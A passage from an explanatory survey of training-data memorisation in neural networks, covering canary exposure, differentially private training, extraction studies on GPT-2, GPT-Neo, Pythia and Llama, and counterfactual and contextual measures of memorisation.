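The canary remained extractable with all three methods. Preventing extraction is a demanding criterion, because a method could make a canary less likely and still leave it ranked ahead of every other candidate. But such a method would not protect the person whose number it is, since the number could still be extracted.

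Carlini and colleagues offer a conjecture about why pressure towards simplicity does not prevent memorisation. A network too small to hold its whole training set has to compress it, and the best way to compress ordinary text is to learn the regularities of the language. A random number has none, so nothing forces the network to replace the exact digits with a general rule. They say that they cannot fully explain the selectivity they observed.

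### Differential privacy

One defence did work. Differential privacy, the guarantee from which Jagielski derives his bound on exposure, compares two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single example. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Let D be the corpus with the canary, D′ the corpus without it, and S the set of models that rank 281265017 first. Nothing in D′ favours that number, so if the top-ranked number of a model trained on D′ is a matter of chance, the probability on the right is one in a billion. With ε = 0.65, e^ε is about 1.9. With δ = 10⁻⁹, the value that Carlini and colleagues used, the probability that a model trained *with* the canary ranks the number first is at most about three in a billion. The guarantee soon becomes meaningless as ε grows. At ε = 89,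 e^ε is a 39-digit number.

To achieve the guarantee, they adapted an algorithm that Martín Abadi and colleagues had published in 2016, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes the ordinary training step in two ways. First, the program computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch and clips it, which means shortening any gradient longer than a fixed limit C:

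clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, C ÷ length of the gradient).

Then it adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients before taking the step:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (sum of clipped gradients + noise) ÷ batch size.

The noise for each parameter comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × C. A larger σ gives a smaller ε.

Carlini and colleagues set C to 10 and trained for 100 epochs on the Penn Treebank with one canary. They mostly used RMSProp, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, because plain gradient descent (SGD) gave much worse models. In the table, ε = ∞ means that they clipped the gradients but added no noise.

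| Training | Optimiser | ε | Test loss | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | RMSProp | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| Private | RMSProp | 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| Private | RMSProp | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Private | RMSProp | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| Private | RMSProp | 2 × 10⁸ | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| Private | RMSProp | 10⁹ | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Clipping only | SGD | ∞ | 2.11 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary | SGD | none | 1.86 | 9.5 |
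| Ordinary | RMSProp | none | 1.17 | 31.0 |

The model trained using RMSProp without differential privacy had an exposure of 31.0, while the six trained with it had exposures between 1.1 and 3.2. A canary that a model had not memorised would have an exposure of 3.2 or more about one time in nine, so none of the six private models shows clear signs of memorisation.

The private models also predicted new text less well, but having learnt less probably does not explain why they memorised less. The private model at ε = 10⁹ had a test loss of 1.26 and an exposure of 2.8, while the convolutional networks had similar test losses, from 1.24 to 1.29, but exposures of 18 to 24. The model trained with ordinary SGD was a far worse language model than any from the private RMSProp runs, yet its exposure was 9.5.

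However, differentially private training gave a test loss of 1.69 at ε = 0.65, where the privacy guarantee is meaningful, compared with 1.17 for ordinary training. The implementation tested was also 10 to 100 times slower.

### Why a limit on each example works

Exposure stayed close to chance with surprisingly little noise, even at ε = 10⁹, where the formal guarantee is worthless. In the blog post, Carlini explains that differential privacy gives an upper bound on what a model could leak, exposure gives a lower bound on what it has memorised, and the truth probably lies in between. The two bounds are very far apart here. If 2.8 were the median exposure of many canaries, Jagielski's formula would give a lower bound on ε of about 1.2, compared with the upper bound of 10⁹.

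Clipping and noise let a network learn what many examples share, but very little from any one example. In a made-up batch of 100 sentences, 99 are ordinary and have gradients of length 2, while one contains a secret random number whose improbable digits give the sentence a gradient of length 20. Clipping at 2 leaves the ordinary gradients unchanged and cuts the long one to a tenth. With σ = 1, the noise in any given direction has a typical size of 2, which is as much as the secret can now contribute. If the other 99 gradients all point in the same direction because the sentences share a pattern of English, they add up to 198, far more than the noise.

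Clipping, which limits the length of each example's gradient, probably prevents much of the memorisation by itself. As training proceeds, ordinary text becomes predictable and its gradients shrink, while the digits of a secret stay improbable until the model has memorised them. The limit therefore affects the secret most. Early stopping, weight decay and dropout have no such limit. Early stopping depends on average loss, which one secret hardly changes, and the other two act on the whole network in the same way regardless of which example produced a gradient.

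Experiments on speech recognition support this explanation. *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2023) reports that clipping each example's gradient, without adding noise, removed almost all the memorisation in large speech models. Clipping the average gradient of the examples on each processor core protected less well, as one would expect if several examples share a single limit. This version takes less computation and can still help. *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024) reports an experiment with four examples per core and canary recordings planted in the training data. With ordinary training, canaries that appeared once had an average exposure of 4.8. With per-core clipping, exposure stayed at its lower bound unless the canaries appeared at least four times.

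The near-total protection at values of ε too large to give a meaningful guarantee was found in one small model with one canary format, so it may not apply to others. Smaller values of ε have also been tested on diffusion models, a type of image generator. *DIME* (2026), a study of membership inference, tested five attacks on diffusion models trained for 500 epochs on 1,000 photographs of faces. With ε at 1, 4 or 10, all five did little better than guessing.

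Google has since used DP-SGD to train a language model from scratch. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which has a billion parameters and an ε of at most 2. The researchers gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy produced some. This test only catches text that the model writes out, so it could miss a canary that ranks first but never appears in the output.

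VaultGemma still performs considerably worse than an ordinary model. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.24, against 39.75 for a non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues judge it comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. Its privacy guarantee applies to single sequences of 1,024 tokens and counts repeated sequences separately. The full guarantee therefore covers a phone number that occurs in one document, if that document enters the training data once, but protection is much weaker for a number that occurs in hundreds of documents.

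## From exposure to recovered text: Enron, Smart Compose and later extraction tests

A secret with high exposure is at risk only if someone can find it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that scoring all 10¹⁶ possible credit card numbers would take 4,100 years on one ordinary graphics processor. To test whether exposure predicts which text can be recovered, they needed a search that could skip most candidates.

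### Searching for the most likely number

The search builds candidates one token at a time. Each token adds zero or more bits to the log-perplexity, so a string never becomes more likely as it grows. The number planted in the Penn Treebank had a log-perplexity of 14.63 bits. If the first three digits of another number already have a log-perplexity of 15 bits, none of the million numbers that begin with those digits can be more likely than the planted one, and the search can skip them all.

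Carlini and colleagues adapted Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. The program keeps a list of partial strings, sorted from most to least likely. At each step it removes the most likely string, gets the model's probability for every possible next digit, and adds the ten longer strings to the list. The first complete number to reach the top must be the most likely of all, because no other string on the list is more likely and adding digits can't raise a string's probability. For a nine-digit canary that the model had fully memorised, this took about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. The search took longer when exposure was lower.

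They then trained many models on the Penn Treebank to the same test accuracy, varying the training settings and the number of canary insertions. The canary was one of about 2³⁰ candidates, so its exact exposure could be at most 30. The search always recovered the canary when its estimated exposure was above 33, and never when the estimate was below 31.

The result follows partly from the definitions. The search returns the most likely candidate, so it succeeds when the canary ranks first, which is what an exact exposure of 30 means. The experiment does show that the search is practical and that the fitted estimate is only slightly too high near the maximum. The sharp threshold also depends on allowing the attacker a single guess. A canary with an exact exposure of 28 counts as a failure here, although only three candidates rank ahead of it.

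### Secrets that nobody had planted

Models might memorise canaries only because they are artificial, so Carlini and colleagues used the Enron emails, in which employees had sent each other real social security and credit card numbers. They removed attachments, quoted replies, automatic messages and emails to the whole company, then trained a separate character-level LSTM for each employee who had sent at least one such number. Each employee's text was between 1.7 and 5.6 MB, about the size of the Penn Treebank, and they stopped training when validation loss reached its minimum.

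The emails contained ten secrets. The six social security numbers had estimated exposures of 10, 13, 13, 16, 22 and 32, and the four credit card numbers had 29, 36, 48 and 52. Within hours, the search recovered the social security number at 32 and the card numbers at 48 and 52. The card number at 36 was not recovered because card numbers have many more possible values than social security numbers. If all 16 digits are free, an exposure of 36 still leaves about 146,000 candidates ahead of the right one.

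The models had probably stored something about the other seven numbers too, because all ten had an exposure of at least 10, and chance alone rarely produces a value that high. Early stopping had therefore failed to prevent models from memorising real secrets as well as planted ones, at least when the models were trained on one person's emails. The attack was less realistic, because the search used the surrounding text, the format of the number and direct access to the model's probabilities, whereas a deployed service usually returns only its most likely output.

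### Smart Compose

Google's Smart Compose, which suggests ways to finish sentences in emails, provided a much larger test. Google trained the model, an LSTM with millions of parameters, on billions of word sequences from millions of users' emails. Carlini and colleagues inserted canaries of five or seven random words into the training data, each between 1 and 10,000 times. They treated the first two and last two words as known, which left one or three to guess.

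The rarest canaries, at one in a billion sequences, had negligible exposure, and even 10,000 insertions raised exposure only to about 10. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, three unknown words allow 8 trillion combinations, and an exposure of 10 means that nearly 8 billion of them rank ahead of the canary. If only one word were unknown, about 20 would rank ahead of it at the same exposure.

Carlini and colleagues attribute the low values to the vast amount of training data, which meant the model processed each canary less often than a model trained for many epochs would. This may explain the result for the rare canaries, but it can't explain the result for those inserted 10,000 times, since the Penn Treebank model processed its canary only once per epoch. The amount of other text between appearances of a canary may matter more, and so may the use of words instead of digits.

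The researchers used the measurements to help choose safeguards. They describe limits on how often unique sequences may occur and how often training may sample them, along with clipping and differential-privacy noise, to remove any measurable exposure. Exposure also became the basis of Smart Compose's regression tests, which engineers repeat to check that a change has not brought back an old fault.

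### Extraction from GPT-2

Measuring exposure requires a known format that supplies alternatives to the secret, but a paragraph of web text has no obvious set of alternatives. Outsiders also cannot plant canaries in a model that a company has already trained. Researchers studying large language models therefore moved to extraction, in which a tester prompts the model and checks whether the output matches training data.

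Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, call a string extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. An extractable string is *k-eidetic memorised* if it occurs in at most k training documents. The correct spelling of a common word occurs in a huge number of documents, so k is large and memorising it is not a concern. Memorising a private person's phone number is more worrying because the number may occur in only one document.

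Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained for about 12 epochs on 40 GB of web pages, after removing duplicate documents. Its training loss was only about 10% lower than its test loss, so they write that GPT-2 does not overfit. It does overfit slightly if overfitting is defined as a gap between average training loss and average test loss. Many people at the time took such small gaps as a sign that large models would not leak their training data.

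The researchers generated many texts with GPT-2, ranked them by several criteria and examined 1,800 of the highest-ranked. With help from OpenAI, they confirmed that 604 contained memorised training text, including the names of 46 people outside the news and the contact details of 16 private individuals. Of 100 texts chosen from one set for low perplexity alone, only 9 contained memorised text. This rose to 59 when the researchers chose texts that had low perplexity but that zlib, an ordinary compression program, could not compress well. The comparison with zlib serves the same purpose as the alternative canaries in the exposure test.

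Some of the recovered strings were random characters found in a single document. This makes them 1-eidetic, because k counts the documents that contain a string, however often it appears in each. Of the nine random strings the study lists, the least repeated was 87 characters long and occurred ten times in its document, so GPT-2 processed it about 120 times over 12 epochs. To measure the effect of repetition, the researchers used a web page that listed links to Reddit, some of them many times. When prompted with the start of a link, the largest GPT-2 produced every tested link that occurred at least 33 times and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest version, with about 120 million parameters, produced none of the links.

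The attack shows that a model can store individual documents even when the average gap is small. It used only finished models, so it does not show when in training GPT-2 stored them. The count of 604 also greatly understates how much GPT-2 had memorised. For example, when always choosing the most likely token, the model continued the prompt "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of π, but continued "pi is 3.14159" with 799.

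### Prompting with the training data

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted models with passages from their training data rather than guessing at prompts. They call a string s *extractable with k tokens of context* if the training data contains a passage of k tokens followed directly by s, and the model, given that passage and choosing the most likely token at each step, outputs s exactly. They chose this measure because exposure requires thousands of computations for each sequence and suits only specially constructed canaries.

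They applied it to GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile, an 825 GB text collection. The continuation was always 50 tokens long. On a sample weighted towards repeated passages, extraction rose with the logarithm of three quantities:

- Model size: a tenfold increase added 19 percentage points.
- Repetition: the more often a passage occurred in the training data, the more likely it was to be extractable.
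- Prompt length: the largest model completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

To test whether larger models were simply better at guessing text, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had not trained on the Pile. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The rates were much lower in a random sample without the weighting. From that sample, they estimate that the largest model could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile that GPT-2 could not.

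The pattern was less regular in other model families. OPT, a family that Meta trained on a deduplicated dataset overlapping with the Pile, showed similar trends but far less memorisation. Its 66-billion-parameter version reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did, so memorisation cannot be inferred from model size alone. *Shared Path* (2025) finds that longer prompts also reveal more memorisation in multilingual models, with some exceptions.

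Later authors use the terms differently. In *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) call text "extractable" only if an attacker can obtain it without access to the training data, and "discoverable" if a tester obtains it by prompting with the training data. By these definitions, the GPT-2 study measured extractable memorisation and the GPT-Neo study measured discoverable memorisation.

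### What an exact match misses

Discoverable extraction became the standard measure in research and in reports on new models, according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). The usual test uses a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation. The result is either yes or no, so the test has the same weakness as the completion test on the Penn Treebank.

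Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia, a family of models also trained on the Pile. The version with 12 billion parameters reproduced the first 36 tokens of a continuation correctly. The next correct token was only its second choice, so the output went astray and the test recorded a failure. Yet with random sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation. Hayes and colleagues therefore ask how many attempts an attacker needs. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

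1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a model has a 16.2% chance of generating the continuation in one attempt, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of generating it at least once. The tester can compute the continuation's probability directly from the model, as with log-perplexity, without making these attempts.

Hayes and colleagues applied the probabilistic test to 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which are part of the Pile. The standard test found 1.3% of them in the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, while unlimited sampling would produce 9.04%. The choice of test can also reverse a comparison between models. A Pythia model with a billion parameters appeared to leak more than a slightly larger GPT-Neo under the standard test, but less under the probabilistic one.

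Running the same prompt a few more times may recover little extra text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, gave the true next 50 tokens in 2.15% of its outputs. It did so at least once in ten attempts for 3.1% of the prompts. Passages that appeared at all did so in about seven of the ten attempts.

With enough attempts, however, a model will sometimes produce text it never trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measure how often this happens by testing similar text from after training ended. They gave OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model with public training data, 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 from the following year. With 10-token continuations, it completed 7.54% of the older passages. The false-positive rate,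 estimated from the newer ones, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. A tester with a good comparison set can therefore answer the objection that output doesn't prove memorisation.

The same study shows how much extraction can miss. For Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, with a recent book by the same author. They counted a 50-token passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than it gave any passage original to the newer book. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to recover only 12.3% word for word. The threshold was about 10⁻²¹, or 70 bits for the 50 tokens, so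 extracting a passage near it would take some 3 × 10²¹ attempts. The 68.5% figure depends on how well a single newer book represents what the model would predict without memorisation.

Exact matching also misses text with small changes. Satvaty and colleagues describe work in which counting close matches doubled the measured memorisation. They also point out that a model can reveal a person's phone number in a newly worded sentence, which neither exact nor approximate matching of the original sentence would catch.

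Researchers still use the yes-or-no test despite these objections. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) applies a version with 32-token prompts and continuations to the Pythia models, but questions whether such a strict criterion is robust. Researchers have also adapted the probabilistic measure to diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that these models leaked less personal information than conventional ones, and were more likely to reproduce text exactly when they filled in fewer tokens per step.

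### Exposure without a canary

Exposure has also been used outside language. *Secrets Everywhere* examines models that predict where a person will go next, trained with early stopping on three-day records of people's locations. Random canaries work badly here because a random sequence of places makes an implausible journey, while the real journeys are both what the model should learn from and what should stay private.

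The study therefore ranks each training journey against at least 100 journeys that follow a similar pattern of movement but were not in the training data. If training on a journey did not affect its rank, about 10% of the training journeys would rank in the top tenth of their comparison groups. For a simple LSTM, the share was 67% in Shenzhen, 21.8% in Shanghai and 88.9% in a Japanese city. The median exposures were 4.19, 1.79 and 5.64, compared with about 1 expected by chance. In the Shanghai data, journeys with stronger signs of memorisation took fewer attempts to reconstruct from their first hours, though the strength of this relationship varied between datasets.

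The researchers also planted a random journey as a canary, in the traditional way. In some models its exposure was much higher than that of most of the real journeys, and in another it was near the bottom of their range. A canary test alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of the risk to actual users.

*Secrets Everywhere* concludes that the models memorise without overfitting, because the loss fell continuously during training. A falling loss and early stopping are evidence against overtraining. But in two of the datasets the models gave nearly all training journeys a higher likelihood than the average for similar unseen journeys, and in Shanghai they did so for 87%. This gap between training data and new data is overfitting, so the study supports only the claim that the models memorise without overtraining.

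## Training with and without one example: counterfactual and contextual measures

Ranking a real journey against similar ones is fair only if the comparison journeys are well chosen. A more direct test for memorisation of a natural example is to train the model again without it and measure how much worse the model does on it. Canaries do not need the second training run, because a model that has not memorised a random digit will have an average loss of at least about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) on it. A news report or a photograph of a bee has no such baseline, because a model may predict it well from the rest of the training set.

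Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned the comparison into a definition for classifiers, which assign a label such as "bird" to a picture:

memorisation of an example = Pr(correct label after training with it) − Pr(correct label after training without it)

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting parameters. If a network labels a picture correctly in 95% of runs with the picture in the training set and in 15% of runs without it, the score is 0.80. A picture that the network labels correctly either way scores about 0. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised if its score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5. The definition covers only the label, so a network can memorise that a blurred picture shows a bee without storing the picture.

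Averaged over the training set, this local measure equals, in expectation, the generalisation gap, which measures overfitting. This is because the first probability averages to the training accuracy and the second to the accuracy on examples that the network did not train on, which is the test accuracy. In the random-label experiments, the gap was about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. But an average memorisation of 0.14 could mean that the network memorised 14% of the labels completely or all of them slightly.

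Measuring the scores directly is impractical because every example needs its own training runs, which means millions of runs for 50,000 examples and a standard error below 0.1. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used the same runs for all the examples. They trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so that about 30% of the networks had not trained on any given picture, and compared the accuracy of the two groups on that picture. They trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet. Their error bound implies a standard error of at most 0.05 for each ImageNet picture. The estimate applies to a training set 30% smaller than the original, in which some pictures no longer have their closest matches.

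About 32% of the ImageNet training pictures scored 0.3 or more. The high-scoring pictures were a mix of unusual views, outliers and mislabelled pictures.

### Why the best accuracy may require memorising

Feldman's explanation for so much memorisation starts from the make-up of real data. The class "bird" contains many subpopulations, such as different species seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few are common and a great many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a large share of all pictures, a pattern called a "long tail". A training set will therefore contain exactly one example of many subpopulations, and a network often cannot do well on a subpopulation until it has trained on at least one example from it.

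If such a single example, or singleton, comes from a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of all pictures, memorising its label can improve accuracy by about 1/n. If it comes from a subpopulation so rare that it will practically never appear again, memorising the label does not improve accuracy. One example is not enough to tell the two cases apart, so a learner can only get the benefit of the useful singletons by memorising the useless ones as well.

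Feldman proved this for a simple model of the data. Compared with the lowest achievable error, a learner's error is higher by at least

τ₁ × (expected number of singletons it gets wrong), where τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] ÷ E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, and α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the probability that it turns up exactly once. τ₁ is therefore the average frequency of the subpopulations that did so. Feldman works through a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A learner that merely guesses the labels of singletons among ten equally common classes gets 90% of them wrong, which raises its error by

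0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 0.07.

This added error is large relative to a lowest achievable error of about 15%. It becomes negligible if hardly any of the data comes from subpopulations with a frequency near 1/n.

The argument also applies to wrong labels. If a mislabelled picture has many similar, correctly labelled pictures in the training set, the learner can infer the right label, and memorising the wrong one may do harm. For a singleton, the given label is usually the best guess available.

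Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by removing the 32% of ImageNet training pictures with the highest memorisation scores. Test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when they removed the same number at random. The memorised pictures thus contributed more to accuracy than average, even though some had wrong labels. Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs of a memorised training picture and a test picture of the same class in which training on the first raised the chance of classifying the second correctly by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 different test pictures. Of these test pictures, 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training picture.

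They found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100. Removing the training pictures in these pairs lowered accuracy on the paired test pictures from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Some of the benefit comes from how the datasets were put together, since pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from one series. But more than 80% of the pairs fell below 0.4, and most of these showed similar things in unrelated photographs.

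*Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) reports that memorised examples were also unusually valuable in image models trained without labels. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further, suggesting that a model can handle new combinations of rare features it has memorised.

The long tail could also explain part of the accuracy lost to differential privacy. Feldman cites an experiment on photographed house numbers in which models trained with differential privacy reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same models trained without it. A model with a strong privacy guarantee cannot memorise individual labels, and the examples that private models get wrong tend to be atypical.

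### Storing details that do not matter

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument from labels, which are only a few bits, to whole examples, which can contain details such as an identity number in an email. In one of the paper's tasks, each example is a list of d yes-or-no features and belongs to one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes the values of a small, randomly chosen set of features, and coin tosses decide the rest. The learner must identify a new example's cluster.

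With only one example from a cluster, a learner cannot distinguish the fixed features from the coin tosses. A new example from the same cluster will match the old one on all the fixed features and about half of the rest, so the learner has to compare the complete lists to recognise it. It must therefore store the coin tosses, even though they have nothing to do with the cluster. In a second task, which imitates language modelling, the learner receives the beginnings of random strings, with occasional errors, and must predict the next symbol. If it has only one copy of a string, it has to store the errors along with the correct symbols.

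Brown and colleagues proved that any learner whose error is close enough to the lowest achievable must store an amount of information proportional to the size of the entire training set, even excluding information that is true of the data in general. The theorem holds for every training algorithm and every type of model. For some mixtures of common and extremely rare clusters, the learner must even store examples that it could have ignored with almost no increase in error if they had been identified in advance. In experiments with artificial data, simple attacks on trained classifiers recovered on average over 97% of the bits of singletons, the examples that were the only ones from their cluster.

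The proofs assume that the clusters are independent, which is a considerable simplification for language, and that the training set is small enough to contain many singletons. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear whether such results carry over to more typical datasets. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, calculated how the necessary memorisation shrinks with more data. In the task with coin tosses, each further example from a cluster cuts it to roughly a quarter of its previous level. For clusters that follow a bell curve in many dimensions, which are closer to the numbers that neural networks work with, it falls only in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

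These results seem to conflict with Carlini and colleagues' premise that out-of-distribution training data is "definitely unhelpful to improving model accuracy". The premise is true by construction for a canary, and Feldman would agree that memorising a true outlier gains nothing. The disagreement is over whether a good learner could avoid memorising such data. An address that occurs once in a corpus may belong to a museum that later texts will mention, or to a private person who will never come up again. A learner that has to predict rare facts well may end up memorising the private address as a by-product of memorising the museum's.

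Some memorisation of secrets is still avoidable. Developers often have information that the learner lacks, so they can recognise that a nine-digit number after the words "social security number" is useless and mask it before training. The theorems also apply only to learners close to the lowest achievable error. There is little sign that the small networks trained on the Penn Treebank had to memorise their canaries to be as accurate as they were, since changing the batch size greatly altered exposure but hardly affected test loss.

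### From labels to documents

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) adapted Feldman's definition to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They replaced the chance of a correct label with the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the true preceding tokens. A document's counterfactual memorisation is the difference in this share between models trained with the document and models trained without it. They used about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections (news, general web pages and Wikipedia). For each collection, they trained 400 language models of 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents, so that about 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not.

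Recipes, tables, texts in capital letters and texts that mixed languages had the highest scores, up to 0.65 among the published samples. A news report about a suspended student scored 0.28. Two articles about stock options scored less than 0.04, because the models could predict either one from the many other articles that used the same template. The hardest documents also scored low, because the models predicted them badly even after training on them.

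Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 epochs, but validation accuracy began to fall at around epoch 5, so the models were overtrained for most of the run. Memorisation kept growing during that time. The counterfactual memorisation score rose consistently for 59% of the news articles, and no article's score fell by more than noise or early instability could explain. This is evidence against the stronger claim from the Penn Treebank experiments, that memorisation grows only while the model is still learning. Counterfactual memorisation was far below its maximum of 1 for most documents, so it could still rise, whereas exact exposure had already reached its maximum.

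By the end of training, accuracy on the training data was 16 to 17 percentage points higher than on the validation data in all three collections. The average document score must therefore have been about 0.16 or 0.17, by Feldman's identity. These models were heavily overtrained, so their scores do not show how much memorisation would have remained with early stopping.

Text repeated in the training data tends to score lower on counterfactual memorisation, because leaving out one copy makes little difference if the model trains on the others. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, the correlation between the number of duplicates and the score was −0.39. Extraction, by contrast, becomes easier with repetition.

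A low counterfactual score can therefore mislead about privacy. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-answer pairs. Of these records, 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 were made up of 100 originals and four near-duplicates of each, with one token of the answer changed. Leaving out a unique record raised the loss on it by 1.41 on average, compared with only 0.50 for a record with near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-duplicates much more closely, with an average overlap of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for the unique ones. An auditor who used only the counterfactual measure would have ranked the more extractable records as safer. Meeus and colleagues recommend also checking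 how much every other training record affects the prediction. For unique records, the largest influence was on average nine times the second largest, while for records with near-duplicates the two were almost equal.

The subsampling method has a further drawback, which Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, point out. An average over hundreds of training runs describes a type of network and not the particular model that a company releases. They estimate memorisation from a single run with a method from econometrics called difference-in-differences:

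memorisation of a batch = (change in log-likelihood of the batch since just before the model trained on it) − (change in log-likelihood of held-out text over the same period)

The held-out text shows how much the model would have improved on the batch without training on it, assuming that predictions of both would have improved in parallel. The result is an average for the batch, so one memorised secret could go unnoticed. *TRAP* (2026) makes the comparison for each example but uses only two models, which makes the estimate noisy.

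### Memorisation as local overfitting

None of these measures was designed to find the moment when a model begins to memorise a string. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, compare three ways to define it. In each, memorisation begins when the loss on a training string falls below a threshold, but the threshold differs:

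| Measure | Threshold for the loss on the string |
|---|---|
| Recollection-based | A fixed value that the researcher chooses |
| Counterfactual | The loss at the same epoch of a model trained without the string |
| Contextual | The lowest loss at any epoch of a model trained without the string |

Extraction tests are recollection-based in this sense, because they measure only how well the model reproduces the string. Ghosh and colleagues object that a model which can count from 1 to 1,000 would pass such a test without having memorised anything. They propose the contextual measure, which uses a model trained without the string as its baseline. This model at first predicts the string better as it learns the language, then worse as it begins to memorise other strings. They treat its best prediction during training as the limit of what learning the language alone can provide. If a model trained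 on the string predicts it better than that, they count the difference as memorisation, which they describe as "local over-fitting" to one string.

An invented example over four epochs shows the difference. The score in each case is (threshold − loss with the string) ÷ threshold, or zero if the loss is at or above the threshold.

| Epoch | Loss with the string | Loss without it | Counterfactual score | Contextual score |
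|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Counterfactual memorisation starts at epoch 2, when the loss on the string is 2.2 with the string in the training data and 2.4 without it. Contextual memorisation starts at epoch 3, when the loss with the string first drops below 2.1, the lowest value reached without it. Recollection-based memorisation starts at epoch 3 if the researcher sets the threshold at 1.5, or at epoch 4 if the researcher sets it at 1.0.

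Ghosh and colleagues prove that contextual memorisation never begins before counterfactual memorisation and never has the higher score. When a model is trained without the string, its lowest loss on the string over all epochs cannot be higher than its loss at the current epoch. If a model trained with the string has a loss below that minimum, it is therefore also below the other model's current loss.

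At epoch 2 of the example, training on the string has only taught the model earlier what the other strings would have taught it by epoch 3. This does no harm to learning, but the models trained with and without the string already differ, so an attacker may be able to infer that the string was in the training data. The counterfactual measure is therefore the better warning of a privacy risk. For a random canary, the two measures are nearly equal, because training on other strings does not help the model predict random digits.

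To compare the measures, Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned 18 models on strings from artificial languages with known grammars. In the main experiments, they trained Mistral-7B with and without each of three strings that occurred with different frequencies. With a fixed threshold of 0.2, memorisation began at epoch 6 for the most frequent string, epoch 10 for the next and epoch 12 for the rarest. The counterfactual and contextual measures reversed this order, because the model could learn most of a frequent string from the strings that resembled it. In larger experiments, they used the loss on test strings of similar frequency instead of retraining the model.

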